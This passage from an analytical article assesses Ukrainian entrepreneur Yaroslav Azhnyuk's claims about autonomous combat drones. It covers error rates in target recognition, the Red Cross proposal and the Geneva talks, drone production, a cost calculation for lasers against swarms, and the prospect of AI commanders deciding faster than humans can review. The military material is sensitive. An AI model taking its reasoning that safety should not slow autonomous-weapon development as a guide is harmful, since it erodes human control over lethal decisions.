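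That reply is about accuracy (whether a weapon hits what someone aimed it at), but the host was asking about recognition (whether it was the right thing to aim at). Terminal guidance improves accuracy and leaves recognition to the pilot. Azhnyuk's prediction could therefore come true because every weapon had level-one software, and that would not justify level three.

To justify level three, investigators would have to compare it with the best alternative, a pilot watching live video, against similar targets in similar places. They would need to measure how many civilians, surrendering soldiers and friendly troops each method hits for every legitimate target it destroys. That would require video from every mission, including those where the link failed, which is difficult to get when a drone destroys its own recording as it explodes. They would also need many missions. Even if all ten drones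 in Ukraine's one-off combat test had hit only legitimate targets, the true rate of wrong strikes could still be as high as one in four, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate was below one in a hundred would take about 300 strikes without a mistake.

The limited evidence so far doesn't support relying on level three yet. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS has said that software trained on most of Ukraine's footage can do little more than tell a tank from a person. If so, it can't tell a soldier from a civilian. Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* also reports her account of a case in which the software classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one, though nobody died.

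Some developers expect target recognition to improve quickly. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces says that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, but he or she calls improvement "just a matter of time". Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, expects the next version of its software to match the best pilots.

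Hipp's demonstration, however, involved recognising Russian combat vehicles, which have distinctive shapes. People are harder to identify as lawful targets, because the laws of war protect soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and they wear the same uniform as the soldiers beside them. Lexus, a Ukrainian drone pilot interviewed in Kirichenko's *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields* (2024), also asked what Ukraine should do if Russian soldiers start dressing as civilians.

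Azhnyuk told Latent Space that parts of the front are "dead zones" with virtually no civilians left, but conceded that an operation against terrorists with civilians nearby involves "a different level of responsibility".

The share of strikes aimed at civilians depends on how many civilians are in the area. Suppose, for illustration, the software correctly identifies 90 per cent of soldiers and mistakes 10 per cent of civilians for soldiers. On an evacuated stretch of front with 99 soldiers for every civilian, only about one strike in 900 would be aimed at a civilian. In a town with ten soldiers and 90 civilians, the software would select nine of each, so half the strikes would be aimed at civilians. The concession will apply to more missions as drones fly farther, because the evacuated strip follows the front line and Ukrainian drones already hit vehicles more than 80 kilometres beyond it.

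The Red Cross is sceptical of this promise. It says in its paper that promoters of new weapons often call them more humane and more precise, yet today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread and indiscriminate devastation. This is a reason to ask for results before accepting the prediction, though it doesn't prove that precise weapons cause more harm, since commanders choose what to attack and how often.

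Azhnyuk's prediction also applies only to harm that the attacker wants to avoid. In August 2026, *Russia Now Using Fully AI-Controlled Drones to Kill Ukrainian Civilians* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that, according to Ukrainian commanders, fully autonomous Russian drones were targeting civilians. Better target recognition helps an army that deliberately targets civilians to kill more of them.

### Safety in a race with Russia

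Azhnyuk made his fifth claim when one of the hosts asked about an AI that would command an entire battle. He said it is very important to think about the safety of such systems, but "that thinking should not slow you down in developing them". He argued that people must be alive to think about the ethics of war, and that a country that falls far enough behind may not survive.

But Russia can reason the same way. Each side then uses the other's haste to excuse its own, both deploy weapons they would have liked to test for longer, and neither keeps its lead. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), a commentary by a reporter who has spent time with Ukrainian drone units, argues that the race is already eroding the rules that distinguish civilians from combatants.

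Lexus gave Kirichenko the usual reply that if Ukraine lags, the Russians might get ahead, "and they do not care how many innocent people they kill". This is hard to rebut as an argument for developing the technology. Ukraine can't end the race by dropping out, and it needs to understand autonomous drones, if only to defend itself against them.

The moral argument is much weaker as a case for using the drones before they are ready, and Ukraine's own forces haven't accepted it. Bondar told Nover that people in every branch she had spoken to said "we don't trust technology yet, so humans have to be in the loop". The forces could already put target recognition and autonomous flight on the same drone and let it strike by itself, but they held off, even in the middle of a war, because the software raised too many false alarms. Bondar describes this as a safety measure more than an ethical one,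 since a drone that confuses the two armies is a danger to the side that launched it.

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College also made a political argument for caution. He told Kirichenko in 2024 that Ukraine had "better slow down" and train its models to distinguish legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, or it would risk its international legitimacy and, with it, American support.

### Ukraine's policy and the company's view of regulation

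When Bondar spoke to Nover in 2025, no Ukrainian law required this caution. The government had only a white paper with no legal force, in which it said it aimed not to limit military AI and also wanted to comply with international law. Bondar saw a contradiction, because there were no international rules on military AI. The prohibition on fully autonomous targeting that Small Wars Journal mentions may consist of military orders, which commanders can change quickly. If the main reason for human control is that the software makes too many mistakes, that reason will weaken as the software improves.

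The Fourth Law says it welcomes international rules. Some Ukrainian military experts fear that such rules could hold Ukraine back while Russia ignores them. When Ukraine's Arms Monitor asked about this, the company strongly disagreed, saying that a framework raises standards for testing and oversight, makes it easier to work with partners, and is "a competitive advantage, not a constraint".

This is hard to reconcile with Azhnyuk's view that safety shouldn't slow development, because better testing takes time. A framework that forbids nothing specific is also easier to welcome. The question came after Ukraine agreed to a ministerial statement at a 2024 summit in Seoul, whose goals were AI security, innovation and inclusiveness. Azhnyuk doesn't appear to have said publicly whether he would support a ban or a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

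Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has also argued for both weapons and rules. The Tribune's *We are living through the most destructive arms race in human history* reported that he told the UN General Assembly in September 2025, "We need global rules now for how AI can be used in weapons." He also said in the speech that "weapons decide who survives", according to the official text, *Speech by the President During the General Debate* (President of Ukraine, 2025).

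On 23 September 2026 he warned the Assembly more urgently that AI could be making decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027. According to *Зеленський*, a report in the Ukrainian newspaper ZN.UA, he said that peace must come before AI starts deciding the fate of the war by itself, and that autonomous weapons are already being tested on Ukrainians.

### The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva agreement

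The Red Cross proposes to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict and those that target people directly. For the rest, it wants limits on the types of target and on where, for how long, in what situations and on what scale armies may use them. The proposal would apply to the kinds of drone Azhnyuk describes roughly as follows.

| Drone and task | Who chooses the target | Under the Red Cross proposal |
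|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 or TFL-2 against a tank the operator has selected | Operator | Not an autonomous weapon |
| Interceptor that finds and attacks Shaheds by itself | Software | Permitted within limits |
| Drone that attacks military vehicles in a marked area | Software | Permitted within limits, if predictable |
| Drone that finds and attacks soldiers in a marked area | Software | Prohibited |

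Everything now used in large numbers would therefore remain legal, as would autonomous defence against Shaheds. The proposal would forbid the part of Azhnyuk's smartphone-directed bomber mission in which the drone selects enemy soldiers to attack. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes a joint statement in which the heads of the UN and the Red Cross call "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line. The drone that hunts vehicles is the hardest case, because the Red Cross also says that AI makes weapons less predictable, and people could argue for years about how predictable a weapon must be.

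Governments considered the question in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries. More than 100 states had been calling for a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, and an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report.

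On 21 November the countries settled for less, agreeing to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument", which might not be legally binding. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation, a division much like the Red Cross's. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

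The consensus rule partly addresses the Ukrainian experts' fear that rules would bind only their own side, because Russia can block any text it dislikes. The more serious worry is that Russia could accept a rule and then break it. A drone that waits for a pilot to choose the target can look identical to one that doesn't, and Azhnyuk points out that an army can now improve its drones overnight with a software update. Inspectors who approved a drone one day therefore could not be sure what it would do the next. The two years of work also run until late 2028, after the year Zelensky warned about, 2027.

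## Warnings to Western governments and forecasts of future war

Azhnyuk worries that Western countries will have too few drones, autonomous or not. He told Latent Space that Ukraine, "not the most industrious nation in the world", made about four million FPV drones in 2025, and that China could make four billion. He thinks Ukraine's allies are falling further behind every year and still buying weapons for the last war.

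### Four million drones and four billion

The Ukrainian figure is plausible. In *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Bateman and Feldstein (2026) put Ukraine's 2025 output at around 4.5 million drones of all kinds, up from 2 million the year before. The Chinese figure looks like a guess, since Azhnyuk gave no calculation. At $400 each, four billion drones would cost $1.6 trillion, roughly six times China's official defence budget, and need 16 billion motors. But China could fall far short of that and still far outproduce everyone else, since even one per cent of four billion is 40 million, about ten times Ukraine's output.

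Azhnyuk says the West is behind China in autonomy technology, mass manufacturing, components and rare earths. His case is strongest on components. Many of Ukraine's supply chains start in China, even though China doesn't sell to Ukraine directly. He names thermal cameras and electric motors as choke points, and the motors need rare-earth magnets. He says these metals occur in many countries, but the West lacks the capacity to refine them, so opening new mines wouldn't be enough.

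He has less evidence on technology. He points out that two of the leading developers of autonomy for small drones, his own company and a group founded by Eric Schmidt, are only about three years old. This suggests that established Western arms makers were slow, but it isn't evidence about China, whose drones, he concedes, the world hasn't seen in action. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, China displayed AI-powered drones at its September 2025 military parade, while an American plan to deploy thousands of cheap drones fell short. But a parade can't show how well the drones work, and Feldstein still considers the United States the leading innovator in high-end drones.

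Azhnyuk's worst case is an attack in which cargo ships or unmanned submarines bring millions of long-range drones within reach of a coast, such as Taiwan's or California's. He argues that the defenders would have too few weapons to stop them at a bearable cost. The scenario leaves out the risk of nuclear retaliation, which might deter an attack that the defenders couldn't stop. Noah Smith, an economics writer who co-hosted the interview, raised the idea that China is the strongest conventional military power. Azhnyuk replied that nobody had enough information to claim this, but "we cannot count it out".

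### Europe, Poland and the United States

Azhnyuk had criticised Europe more harshly at a defence forum in Lviv in August 2025. According to dev.ua's *How many FPV drones did your country produce last year?*, he told his audience that their countries had made either no FPV drones or too few to see without a microscope. He complained that European arms makers hadn't truly joined the arms race, and that governments kept years-long procurement cycles that everyone knew didn't work. He also attacked Europe for still buying Russian gas, and asked why German exports of components to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had grown tenfold, implying that the goods went on to Russia.

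Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s defense tech leader challenges western strategic assumptions* reports that, at the same forum, he mocked armies for planning to be ready in 2027, 2029 or even 2031. He said the technology in use today will be redundant in a couple of years. Europeans kept describing each crisis as a wake-up call, he said, but "hearing a wake-up call is not the same as waking up".

By April 2026 Azhnyuk thought little had changed. He told Latent Space that over the previous year Ukraine and Russia had moved from the drone technology of 2025 to that of 2026, while Europe had only moved from that of winter 2022 to that of spring 2022. He said Poland had bought about 100 tanks and four submarines but did not have 1,000 people who could operate an FPV drone. He compared this to 1939, when Poles took pride in their cavalry and the enemy came with aircraft and tanks.

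These are impressions from his visits to European capitals, and he offers no measurements. He thinks the United States also made less than a year's progress, but there he cites the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, where the longest distance was about ten kilometres. Ukrainian units have little use for an FPV drone that can't fly at least 20. He was still more hopeful about the Americans, saying that a month in the country had left him excited, while European capitals usually left him depressed.

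Analysts who don't sell drones share the general worry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that countries that fail to adapt risk preparing for a kind of war that no longer brings decisive results. Bateman, who worked at the Pentagon about ten years ago, recalls that staff there already knew the future lay with small, cheap weapons. He blames the delay in adopting them on military culture and doctrine, and on members of Congress who protect expensive projects in their districts.

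### A $3 million laser against $500 drones

Azhnyuk illustrates the cost problem with a conversation at an American army conference in Europe in 2025. A representative of Raytheon, the American arms maker, told him that a 10-kilowatt laser could bring down an FPV drone in about three seconds. Azhnyuk remembers the price as around $3 million, which would buy 6,000 drones at $500 each. He doubted that the laser could handle even 600 arriving at once.

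A rough calculation suggests that it would fail much sooner. Suppose the laser can hit drones from two kilometres away and they fly at 80 kilometres an hour. They cover that distance in 90 seconds, so at three seconds per drone the laser stops 30 of them and the 31st gets through. The first 30 drones cost $15,000 in total.

Most of the assumptions favour the laser. It sees every drone at the full two kilometres, works as quickly at long range as at short range, never misses and needs no time to turn from one target to the next. The air is clear, and the drones don't dodge or hide behind trees. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the drones all arrive together and that the laser has no help from guns, jammers or nets. Small changes make a large difference:

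| Assumption | Drones stopped | Cost of those drones |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | $15,000 |
| One extra second to re-aim | 22 | $11,000 |
| Laser first sees the drones at 1 km | 15 | $7,500 |
| Laser needs only one second per drone | 90 | $45,000 |

The laser is worth more than the $15,000 of drones it can destroy in one raid, because it can fire again the next day. If 6,000 drones came in 200 raids of 30, it would destroy them all and earn back its price. But the attacker chooses how many to send at once. Each additional laser costs the defender $3 million, 200 times the $15,000 the attacker must spend on extra drones to counter it. Azhnyuk rejects building a more powerful laser because it would be heavier, more expensive and harder to replace along a long front. He thinks the army needs a weaker, cheaper one that does the same job.

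The economics are better for the defender against larger drones. Feldstein says a Shahed costs $20,000 to $30,000, and that defenders have been firing missiles worth $500,000 or $1 million at them. At a cruising speed of 220 kilometres an hour, a Shahed would cross the two kilometres in 33 seconds. If the laser still needed three seconds for each, it would stop ten, worth $200,000 to $300,000. Ukraine is already using its Blysk laser this way, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, notes that it has brought down its first jet-powered Geran, Russia's name for its Shahed-type drones. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the general problem as finding a defence that is cheaper than its target.

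### The advice and the objections to it

Azhnyuk's first recommendation for the United States was to learn from Ukraine's hundreds of specialised companies, its soldiers and commanders at every level, and the way its government organises the market. He calls Ukraine a "defense valley", by analogy with Silicon Valley. He also wants faster procurement, which he thinks Drone Dominance has started and the Pentagon should greatly expand. And he wants armies to rely less on weapons like a $14 billion aircraft carrier, and more on cheap ones they can buy in quantity and improve quickly.

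It is hard to stockpile drones in large numbers and also keep them up to date. If drones become obsolete within a couple of years, a country that stockpiles them in peacetime will have millions of obsolete ones when war comes. Small, frequent orders would suit such a country better than one enormous purchase, because they keep factories and designers busy.

American officers often reply that a war in the Pacific would be very different from the war in Ukraine. Azhnyuk agrees, but points to Ukraine's success with sea drones and to the Shahed's range of up to 2,000 kilometres, which would cover many islands and ships. His answer works for long-range drones but weakens the comparison of four million with four billion. An FPV drone flies 30 or 40 kilometres, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. A million FPV drones at $400 each would cost as much as only 13,000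 to 20,000 Shaheds.

Smith also objected that the United States made few weapons just before the Second World War and then outproduced everyone. Azhnyuk largely agreed, adding that it helped not to be under attack. Ukraine's growth also shows how fast a country can expand production when it has to. But Ukraine used Chinese parts, which the United States couldn't buy if it were at war with China, so the objection weakens his warning about factories more than his warning about components.

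He also gives evidence against his own claim that the side with more manufacturing capacity wins. Russia is far larger than Ukraine but hasn't beaten it, and he says the United States didn't win a full victory over Iran either. He takes this to suggest that America could hold out against China, and says that a country's willingness to suffer matters too. Smith objects that Ukraine and Iran both relied on Chinese supplies. Azhnyuk partly accepts this but says Ukraine depended little on them in the first months of the invasion.

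Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in his advice to Western governments. In October 2026, according to Stanislavova, his companies launched Project Foundation, a plan to quadruple Europe's output of thermal sensors and double America's within three years. They are also exploring camera production in the United States with Performance Drone Works, developing an interceptor with the Danish firm Terma and working on drone manufacturing in Lithuania. A government that learned from Ukrainian firms, bought cheap drones and replaced Chinese thermal cameras would be an ideal customer for them. This doesn't make his advice wrong, and the deals suggest that some Western companies already accept it. But governments should get independent evidence before accepting his priorities, particularly as thermal cameras are near the top of them.

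His advice is also less radical than his jokes about tanks suggest. He told Latent Space that armies still need artillery, and that in a war with China nobody should discount aircraft, carrier groups or long-range missiles. Ukrainian commanders had told him that an operation to retake land combines dozens of types of drone with aircraft, tanks, reconnaissance and logistics. He thinks tanks are becoming less useful, but that better protection against drones might reverse this. If it does, Poland's tanks could still prove useful, and its mistake would be having too few drone pilots and defences.

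### The forecasts and their record

Azhnyuk has made several predictions, and three of them are specific enough to check by December 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated demonstrations of full autonomy | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 | Correct, on a loose definition |
| Guidance on most frontline drones | September 2025 | March to June 2026 | Probably wrong |
| Full autonomy "happening as we speak" | April 2026 | At once | Correct for trials and limited use |
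| Infantry still needed "for a while" | April 2026 | No date | Holding |
| Humanoid robots in combat | April 2026 | About 2031, perhaps 2036 | Not yet due |
| More countries seeking nuclear weapons | April 2026 | Next two decades | Not yet due |

He told the Kyiv Independent in mid-2025 that "singular demos" of full autonomy would definitely appear by the end of the year. Some had probably taken place already. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a Ukrainian "mother drone" that, according to the government, could find and strike targets by itself with two smaller FPV drones. Ukraine had tested it in battle by May 2025. The test in which Ukrainian drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers took place around mid-2024, though Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as unconfirmed.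 These reports mainly concern finding and attacking targets, so they don't establish that anyone had demonstrated all five levels on Azhnyuk's scale.

In the same interview, he judged that the Russians were about where Ukraine had been a year earlier. That was doubtful even then. The Institute for the Study of War had just relayed reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day that chose their own targets and struck without an operator's approval. They flew in test groups of two to six.

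In September 2025, The Fourth Law and Vyriy Drone, a large FPV manufacturer, announced mass production of drones with terminal guidance. Azhnyuk expected most frontline drones to carry similar systems within six to nine months, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Feldstein says that only about 10,000 of the 2.4 million drones in use in 2024, or 0.4 per cent, had any AI. No public count exists for mid-2026, but The Fourth Law's modules could have reached only a minority of new FPV drones. By September, 70 per cent of the National Guard's drones were fibre-optic, Vivdych reported, and these need guidance software much less.

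Price may explain the delay. Feldstein says that guidance systems costing around $100 don't work very well, and that better ones can double the price of a drone, in which case the success rate must also double for the army to break even. Azhnyuk insists that his module, at about $70, is both cheap and good. He told the Kyiv Independent that many systems lock on to a group of pixels that may not stay in the middle of the vehicle, whereas his recognises the vehicle's outline and steers for the centre. If he is right, the forecast failed because factories couldn't make enough good modules or because units preferred cable, but if Feldstein is right, many units had good reason not to buy guidance systems.

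In April 2026, Azhnyuk said full autonomy was "happening as we speak", which was true of experiments. That spring, Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts, and concluded that neither side had yet fielded a weapon that navigates, finds, selects and strikes without a pilot. The separate functions were already common. One developer in the National Guard said both sides had the complete capability but rarely used it, and expected adoption to grow over the next 18 months. In September, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) still reported that AI couldn't fully replace the operator.

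Since then, Russia has made the most visible advances. Yildirim reports that experts described the AI-guided drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July as experimental. On 2 December, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska reports that some Russian designs can also find, select and attack targets without an operator. She adds that analysts think Russia is using its recent daytime raids to train and calibrate such systems for later attacks.

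The forecast about infantry has been right so far, even though drones do a growing share of the fighting. Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that in September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at over 95 per cent and called for an "Army of Robots". That figure counts attacks, and soldiers still hold the ground. Azhnyuk would normally allow ten years before humanoid robots become useful in combat, but thinks five is possible because AI is improving so fast.

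Azhnyuk expects other countries to conclude from Ukraine's experience that only nuclear weapons provide credible deterrence. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after the Soviet collapse in return for security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum, and Russia invaded anyway. Iran will be an early test of his forecast. On another episode of Bateman's podcast, the nuclear expert James Acton put the odds of an Iranian nuclear weapon within three years at 50 per cent.

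### Swarms and AI generals

In the longer term, Azhnyuk expects swarms of drones to be protected by other swarms, with AI directing them under a human general. The drones in a swarm must communicate to divide up targets and to reassign the work when one of them goes down, so swarms bring back some of the dependence on radio that autonomy was meant to remove. Short links between neighbouring drones are harder to jam than a pilot's 20-kilometre link, but they still have to work during a battle.

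Azhnyuk's own company told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that people overuse the word "swarm", often applying it to basic coordination or to drones that merely recognise one another by sight. The Russian groups of two to six fit that description at least partly, since their drones had wings of different colours so that they could identify each other. Ukrainian practice seems to go somewhat further. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, small squads running software from the American startup Swarmer decide among themselves which drone attacks first and when. This is real coordination, but it is much simpler than managing hundreds of drones that defend one another.

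Azhnyuk proposes a protecting swarm to solve the laser problem. He imagines an armoured vehicle carrying hundreds of small interceptors that take off when an attacker approaches. A soldier may notice an FPV drone only 100 or 200 metres away, which at 80 kilometres an hour leaves 4.5 to 9 seconds. No pilot could launch and steer several interceptors in that time, so software would have to do it. If each interceptor cost about as much as the drone it destroyed, the defender would spend roughly one dollar for each dollar the attacker spent, rather than the 200 it would spend by adding lasers.

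Smith asked how soon one AI could take in all the battlefield data, choose the targets and command the whole force. Azhnyuk said that "technically, it could be done now", with some engineering, but that deploying it at every level from platoon upwards would be harder. He accepted that such a system would also give orders to soldiers on its own side and decide whose lives to risk.

Azhnyuk worries about an enemy whose AI makes decisions a thousand times faster, and he thinks an army would have to match that speed. If officers now take ten minutes to agree on a strike, a system that fast would take 0.6 seconds. A human general might therefore have less control than the rank suggests. The general could set aims and limits beforehand and stop the operation, but couldn't review each decision.

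The Fourth Law's timetable is slower than its founder's remarks suggest. The company expects to need operators for at least another two to three years, and says autonomous systems may perform "certain standardized missions" alone within five to ten years. Bondar of CSIS estimates that people will be able to fully rely on the machines in 10 to 15 years, and CSIS describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration for now. Both Azhnyuk and Bondar could be right, because he was talking about what engineers could build and she about what an army could trust. Azhnyuk's record so far favours the longer timetable for widespread use, because the demonstrations arrived on time but mass adoption of even the simplest level of autonomy did not.
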